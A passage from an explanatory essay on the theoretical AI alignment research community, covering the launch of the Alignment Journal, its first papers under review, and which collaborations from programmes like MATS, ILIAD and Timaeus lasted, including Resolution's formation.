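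Unlike the proceedings, the journal is archival, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. They must also post a preprint, normally on a standard academic server. Theorists who usually write for the Alignment Forum will therefore have to put their papers where academics look.

Reviewers earn more than at ODYSSEY. In a sample schedule from April 2026, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, earned $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early earned $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the reviewer abstract. The managing editors considered roughly $3,000 a paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students, cannot accept money. The editors plan to let them direct the payment to a charity, but admit this is a weaker incentive.

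### Objections in the announcement threads

One commenter on the journal's announcement thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that was not yet clear even to its author. Riedel replied that a journal can only review a subject well if it has a good editor for it, and that a new technical journal could suffer from "even a slight perception of softness". Riedel also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and invited people to compile examples of philosophy worth publishing. The journal eventually included moral philosophy in its scope, but its demand for precision would still exclude much of what the commenter had in mind, so early work of this kind will probably stay on forums.

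Another reader objected to the name. They studied which AI systems are safe even without sharing human values, and thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal's scope better. A different commenter said the announcement was full of LessWrong vocabulary, such as "key bets" and "counterfactually positive impact", and warned that academics might not feel it was meant for them. This was a useful criticism because the journal was meant to bring academics and forum writers together. The editors said they tended to talk that way, and promised more conventional wording.

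One commenter asked whether AI companies might offer support to make their own kind of research more prestigious. An editor replied that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, and that donations from individual employees were more plausible. Someone else proposed that authors stake money that they would lose if reviewers rejected their paper as AI-generated junk. The editors worried that university administrations would object, and cited *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and apparently hasn't been overwhelmed by bad submissions.

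The editors expect to reject low-quality papers by hand at first. They plan to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they take responsibility for what they write and reviewers disclose their use. AI can help find errors, but there is some evidence that it is worse at judging importance. The AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI-written review. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones for spotting technical errors, but the reviews were weak on novelty and significance. Theorists will therefore still need specialists to judge whether a correct theorem is important.

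### The journal at its opening

The editors had hoped to take initial submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions were open. The journal's homepage then listed four papers under review and no published articles.

| Paper under review | Subject | Reviewers found |
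|---|---|---|
| *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* | When a panel of imperfect AI reviewers can safely approve another agent's actions | 0 of 2 |
| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | When optimising an approximate version of human values leads to catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
| *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* | How an observer can reconstruct an environment from an agent's choices | 1 of 2 |
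| *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* | The limitations of 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

The paper on delegation makes the kind of claim the editors asked for. Suppose a person values speed and accuracy equally, while one AI reviewer judges plans only on speed and another only on accuracy. If both reviewers rate a plan as an improvement, it must be better for the person too, even though neither reviewer shares the person's aims. The paper proves which panels of reviewers have this property, and when a panel keeps it even if some reviewers' disapproval is ignored.

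The paper on world models is Santiago Cifuentes's work from the Dovetail fellowship, and the one on fragile values recommends quantilizers, which an AI Safety Camp team studied in 2023. The journal can bring work from small remote groups to readers who never attended their calls. Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper if the editor approves, so a mathematician with no contacts in the field can start a serious discussion with an author. The editors are also developing AI tools to find experts they would not know through colleagues or citations.

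Review puts fewer people in contact than a conference does. Reviewers also stay anonymous until the editors accept a paper, so a rejected author may never learn who understood the work well enough to criticise it. Reviewers may also be hard to find. At the opening, the four papers had only three of the nine reviewers they needed, even though the journal pays reviewers.

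## Which collaborations lasted?

Several of the best-known groups in theoretical alignment have members who attended the same conferences or training programmes, but it is harder to establish whether they started working together because of this.

It is reasonable to call a collaboration lasting if people who met or began working together through a venue are still publishing together or working at the same organisation at least a year later, and a source credits the venue. A shorter minimum would be too easy to meet, since a MATS extension alone can last 12 months.

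In the table, a case is "credited" if participants credit the venue, "inferred" if only dates and attendance lists make a connection likely, and "unsupported" if neither kind of evidence ties it to a venue. Credit from participants is the best evidence, although people tend to be generous to programmes that helped them.

| Collaboration | Possible venue | Evidence that it continued | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
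| Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood | AI Safety Camp, 2024 | Joint paper in 2026 | Credited |
| Evan Hubinger and Johannes Treutlein | MATS, 2022 | Same employer since 2024 | Credited |
| Timaeus | MATS, 2022–23, and a Berkeley conference, 2023 | Joint position paper by 2025 | Credited, but some founders already knew one another |
| Vanessa Kosoy and a MATS fellow | MATS, 2022 | Long-term position by late 2023 | Credited by the mentor |
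| Adam Shai and Paul Riechers (Simplex) | ILIAD, 2024 and 2025 | Joint MATS stream in 2026 | Inferred for later contact, not for how they met |
| Kosoy and Alex Appel | MIRI's workshops and internships | Two years of work on one theory | Inferred |
| Resolution | None identified | Less than a year old | Unsupported |

Altair and Harwood, who started as a camp team and went on to run Dovetail, pass both parts of the test. So does Treutlein, a MATS fellow in summer 2022. On the MATS website, he describes the programme as a "matchmaker" between him and Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI. They wrote a paper on the risks of using AI systems as predictors, and since 2024 both have worked at Anthropic. Treutlein also published a theoretical paper on how to reward forecasters for honesty when a forecast can change the outcome. But his job at Anthropic is to stress-test alignment methods, so the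 collaboration has lasted longer than his work on theory.

### How Timaeus began

Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, has the best-documented origins of these groups. Only some of its founders came to it through a conference, workshop or training programme.

Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer who found Sumio Watanabe's work a few years before he took up AI safety, as he explained in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later one of ILIAD's organisers, then emailed him to ask whether Watanabe's theory could contribute anything to alignment. Murfet never answered the first email, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, as Murfet told Filan (2024) in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

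Murfet's first answer was no. As a mathematician he could follow the work of Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, but it seemed far from statistical learning theory. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and thinking about his own career. He had valued mathematics as a slow collective effort in which he might bring a result forward by decades, but this was a much weaker reason to continue if AI systems would soon produce the same result in seconds. He also credits conversations with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared about alignment. He mentions no conference or fellowship in his account of this change.

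Metauni, an online community that held seminars in Roblox, may have helped. In their 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, the team traced Murfet's first plan for using the theory in alignment to metauni. Murfet had founded the community himself, so it gave him a place to develop his ideas rather than recruiting him.

Jesse Hoogland, by contrast, came through a training programme, MATS, which he joined in winter 2022–23 after earning a master's degree in theoretical physics and co-founding a health-technology startup. He was in Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, not a theory stream. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* profile, he became interested there in how AI systems develop during training, and he calls the programme "the inflection point" in his career.

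While at MATS, Hoogland wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to singular learning theory. He thanked Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel and Edmund Lau (later of the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI) for their comments, so the future founders were exchanging drafts before they held a conference. Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, another founder, had the same degree from the University of Amsterdam and may have met there.

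### From a conference to a research agenda

The conference opened online on 19 June 2023 and moved to Berkeley from 24 June to 2 July. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person. In *Singularities against the Singularity*, the organisers listed "seed new research collaborations" among the conference's aims. The team wrote in its Manifund proposal that the event "culminated" in a research agenda called developmental interpretability.

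The agenda starts from a prediction about how learning proceeds. If the loss (the measure of a model's errors) near some setting of the parameters is a sum of squares, one for each parameter that matters, then the learning coefficient is half the number of those parameters. If ten parameters matter, it is 5. At another setting, where two of the ten can change without affecting the loss, it is 4.

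If the first setting fits the data better by 0.01 per example, its advantage after n examples is 0.01n, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of (5 − 4) log n. A Bayesian learner will therefore prefer the simpler setting until about 650 examples, then switch to the more accurate one. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for such switches, or phase transitions, to find out what a network learns at each stage.

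Developers do not train neural networks in this Bayesian way, so the group had to test whether the prediction also holds for ordinary training. Murfet told Filan that a language model with about three million parameters went through four or five stages during training, most of them hard to see in the overall loss. In a later AXRP episode, *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland described measuring the learning coefficient of individual parts of a small language model. These measurements helped the team find a circuit that closes quotation marks and brackets in the right order. By the time of its interview with The Cognitive Revolution, the group had applied its methods to models with seven billion parameters.

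The agenda gained a permanent team when Timaeus launched in October 2023. According to Timaeus, a $142,000 grant raised through Manifund funded the launch. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, was one of the four lead funders and became an adviser, so their relationship continued after the fellowship.

MATS credits two conferences with producing the agenda, but one of them came too late to have done so. Timaeus planned its Oxford conference on developmental interpretability for November 2023, after the team had published the agenda and founded the organisation. The collaboration therefore began before the meeting, which could still have strengthened it.

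### Who stayed with Timaeus

The group delivered much of the joint work it had promised. The funding proposal included studies of phase transitions in a small artificial model and in the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, and papers on both subjects followed. In its report on its first four months, Timaeus noted that two of its early papers had been mostly or entirely finished before the launch. Some of the early output therefore owes more to the founders' collaboration than to the new organisation.

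Hoogland told Filan in 2024 that the members divided the work, with Murfet and his students concentrating on the fundamental theory while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to scale the tools up to the most advanced models. Murfet later left his tenured post at the University of Melbourne to join Timaeus full-time.

The position paper *SLT for AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) lists ten authors. At least nine of them also appear in Timaeus's launch announcement from nearly two years earlier, which is strong evidence that the group stayed together.

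The same list suggests that few of them first met at the Berkeley conference. Five of the ten helped run the conference or were listed as speakers. Farrugia-Roberts and Liam Carroll had both been Murfet's students. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll* profile, Carroll completed a thesis with Murfet on phase transitions in neural networks in 2021, two years before the conference. That leaves at most three people whom the group could have met there, and they too may have had earlier contact. The conference probably contributed most by turning a loose set of contacts into a team with a plan.

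It also reached people who never joined the team. Filan took a week off to watch the lectures and asked basic questions that are still on the recordings. He later interviewed Murfet and Hoogland about their research. The interviews helped spread the ideas, but they would not meet the test for a lasting collaboration.

### Simplex

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers run Simplex, which looks for the belief states of computational mechanics inside neural networks. If a process has three hidden states, a belief about its current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Every possible belief is then a point in a triangle, and each new observation moves the point. Shai and Riechers look for the corresponding shape in a network's activations.

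Both were on the lists for the first two ILIAD conferences, and they led a MATS stream together in autumn 2026. So they have appeared at the same venues for more than two years and are now at the same organisation.

Attendance lists cannot show how the two met. The organisers had chosen both as speakers before the first ILIAD opened, so the conference probably did not bring either of them into alignment research. But it may have helped specialists in singular learning theory and agent foundations hear about their work, and helped anyone who wanted to pursue it find them.

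Iliad hopes to incubate research groups "similar to Timaeus and Simplex", but it does not claim to have created either one. It has made their subject easier to enter by spending a day of the first Intensive on the geometry of belief states. It may therefore have helped later collaborators more than it helped the two founders.

### Kosoy's collaborators

The Alignment Journal credits Kosoy and Appel with originating infra-Bayesianism. Both had attended MIRI's workshops for newcomers, two years apart, and both had other roles at the institute. MIRI is therefore a plausible link, but they could as easily have met through a forum or a colleague as at an event.

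Appel was still publishing exercises on the theory two years after the first posts about it. Both of them worked on the theory well beyond the one-year limit, but no participant credits a particular workshop, so the link to one is only inferred.

The evidence is better for the fellow from Kosoy's 2022 MATS stream who took a long-term position on the learning-theoretic agenda. By Kosoy's account, the fellow was still working on the agenda about a year after starting through MATS. Kosoy mentioned the position while inviting applications for the next cohort, and so had a reason to choose a success. Still, anyone who knows the fellow can easily verify the job, and taking a job is a stronger sign of commitment than writing a forum post.

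Posts of this kind need an employer. The Alignment Journal now lists Kosoy as director of AI research at ALTER and principal research scientist at CORAL. A mentor with an institution can hire a promising fellow instead of sending them elsewhere, as mentors who live on grants usually have to.

### Sequent becomes Resolution

Researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus announced Sequent Research, now called Resolution, on 10 June 2026, the date on Jacob Pfau's forum profile. Two weeks later, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend's formal verification startup had taken the name Sequent about a month before. The new name refers partly to "resolution of singularities", a technique that Watanabe's theory depends on. It replaces a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one that is easier to analyse.

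Resolution named seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Pfau came from AISI, and Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden had worked together since 2023, so their collaboration has continued through a change of organisation. Gietelink Oldenziel, the fourth member of the team that ran the Berkeley conference, is not a founder.

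None of the founders' announcements credits a conference or fellowship with bringing AISI and Timaeus together. Irving wrote in his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a new alignment nonprofit. The launch post cites the two teams' experience of working together as a main reason for the merger.

Lau may have been one of the links. He had commented on Hoogland's draft during MATS, and in 2023 he wrote a paper with Murfet. By November 2025 he was at AISI, where he played a leading role in its call for research on learning theory, according to the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* page. That month he answered questions at the six-week Sydney programme, which Murfet co-organised. People from the two teams spent time together there about seven months before the launch, but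 Lau and Murfet had known each other for years, so any role the programme played in the merger is speculation.

The venues contributed indirectly, since half of the new organisation grew out of Timaeus. But Resolution's reasons for merging are also a criticism of relying on venues. Resolution argues that researchers make the fastest progress when they work in the same building and talk regularly. If superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times. Over three years they would have six exchanges, or three if they relied on a yearly conference.

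One of its examples is debate between AI systems. A proof that the best strategies in a debate are safe is of little use if training never reaches them. Game theorists would find the strategies, and learning theorists would study whether training can reach them. Both groups can learn of the question at a conference, but answering it may take months of joint work.

According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the charitable funder promised Resolution $108 million outright and another $52 million if hiring and computing needs justify it. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would make it larger than the planned Agent Foundations meeting at Carnegie Mellon. Many of them will be based in Berkeley, and others will work remotely from places such as London and Melbourne.

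A large employer could keep theorists together better than any event, but Resolution acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer of them to found other groups. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so newcomers would still depend on MATS, Iliad and similar programmes, which need those same experienced researchers as mentors.

### Collaborations that ended or changed direction

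People seldom announce the end of a collaboration, so the known failures are probably a small part of the total. MIRI's team of early MATS fellows stopped its joint research, the Agent Foundations Field Network raised little money, and Kosoy's own mentorship programme never ran.

Kosoy's programme failed for lack of money, although its stipends would probably have cost less than a two-thousandth of Resolution's grant. Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed its funding only six weeks after their first conversation. This does not prove that funders misjudged Kosoy's proposal, since Resolution had well-known founders, a large plan and more favourable timing, but it does show that a collaboration's survival can depend on who asks for money and when.

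Other people left theory but stayed in AI safety. Thomas Larsen trained in theory under John Wentworth in one MATS cohort and Nate Soares in another, then worked at MIRI. According to the MATS website, he left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and later joined the AI Futures Project.

The groups that have done best do experiments alongside theory. Timaeus and Simplex both study trained neural networks, so their members can publish experimental results while the theory develops. Dovetail, an exception, has kept a small group working on agents while running few experiments, but it has also depended on short fellowships. Lasting collaborations are therefore more common in some areas of theory than in others. Even if a programme had the same effect on people in every area, more of its interpretability teams could survive.

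A collaboration can also last for years without succeeding. In 2023, the future founders of Timaeus wrote on Manifund that they expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years. They produced new measurements and found structures inside small models. But in 2026, after joining forces with AISI's researchers, they wrote that no theory nonprofit, including Timaeus, had yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models.

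### Would they have met anyway?

The counterfactual effect of a venue is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If ten participants form lasting collaborations and eight would have done so anyway, the effect is two. The programmes select people who are already motivated and able, so many of them might have formed lasting collaborations without attending.

Researchers can also find collaborators through forums and email. Gietelink Oldenziel reached Murfet by writing to him twice. Garrabrant and Abram Demski knew each other from a LessWrong meetup before they formed their MIRIx group. People who care enough about a problem to look for collaborators will often find them, especially in a field where few people work on any one question.

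Some of the ties also came from universities. Farrugia-Roberts and Carroll had met Murfet through their degrees, so they could have worked with him on singular learning theory without a conference. But a university alone might not have given them a reason to apply the theory to alignment. Carroll's later research received money from Lightspeed Grants, and after that his post at the Gradient Institute was funded jointly with Timaeus.

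Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet, helped Hoogland introduce singular learning theory to alignment researchers, co-founded Timaeus, and then helped organise both ILIAD and the Agent Foundations meeting. Some of the apparent effects of venues may be due to his persistence in trying to get mathematicians to work on alignment. If so, finding another organiser like him would achieve more than copying the format of a successful conference.

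Funders can attract researchers without holding an event. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The successful applicants included the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who want to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. MIRI had struggled to keep senior academics like these involved through its workshops.

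Another of the funded projects, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, uses a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This is close to a problem that Murfet's group faces, the gap between Bayesian theory and the way developers train networks. A grant call can bring physicists to a neighbouring question, but it does not ensure that they will talk to Murfet. A conference could add the most once both groups have money and a reason to meet.

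Marius Hobbhahn makes the strongest claim for a venue. He leads Apollo Research, where most of the work is experimental, and writes on the MATS website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. He explains, plausibly, that founders have to know and trust one another, and that MATS let them watch each other work for months before they committed to anything. They would learn much less about each other from an email exchange or a week at a conference.

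Larsen's account is less encouraging for theory. Larsen writes that the alternative to MATS would have been to study infra-Bayesianism alone, out of a liking for mathematics and without a view of which parts of alignment mattered. Larsen thinks MATS more than tripled the speed of Larsen's learning about alignment. If so, the programme improved Larsen's understanding, but it may also have lost Kosoy's agenda a potential contributor. A count of lasting collaborations in theory would reflect only the loss.

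All these accounts come from people whose careers went well. MATS has testimonials on its website from 13 alumni, about 2.5% of the 527 or more people it has trained. It also reports that 80% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That figure covers far more people, but it does not separate theorists from others or show how many would have entered the field without MATS. The founders of Timaeus had a similar incentive when they told potential donors that their agenda "would not exist without us". Murfet's contribution does seem to have been essential, but that doesn't show that the events where the collaborators met were essential too.

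A venue can also matter by making a meeting happen sooner. Murfet once valued his own mathematics in this way, for doing sooner what someone else would eventually have done. If two theorists would have met three years later anyway, a conference lets them start working together three years earlier. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years will consider this almost as valuable as creating the collaboration, while people with longer forecasts will value it less.

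MATS could measure part of its effect by comparing applicants it admitted with those it almost admitted. In summer 2026, 36 theory applicants received offers and 39 were on the waiting list. MATS could survey both groups a year later about their collaborators. The groups are probably similar in ability, although mentors presumably preferred the people they chose, and some people on the waiting list may have found a place later.

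One cohort would be too small to measure the programme's effect reliably. If the programme doubled the rate of lasting collaborations from 5% to 10%, about four people in the first group and two in the second would have one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The standard error of the difference in rates would be about six percentage points. Nine cohorts of this size, which would take three years at the present pace, would reduce it to about two.
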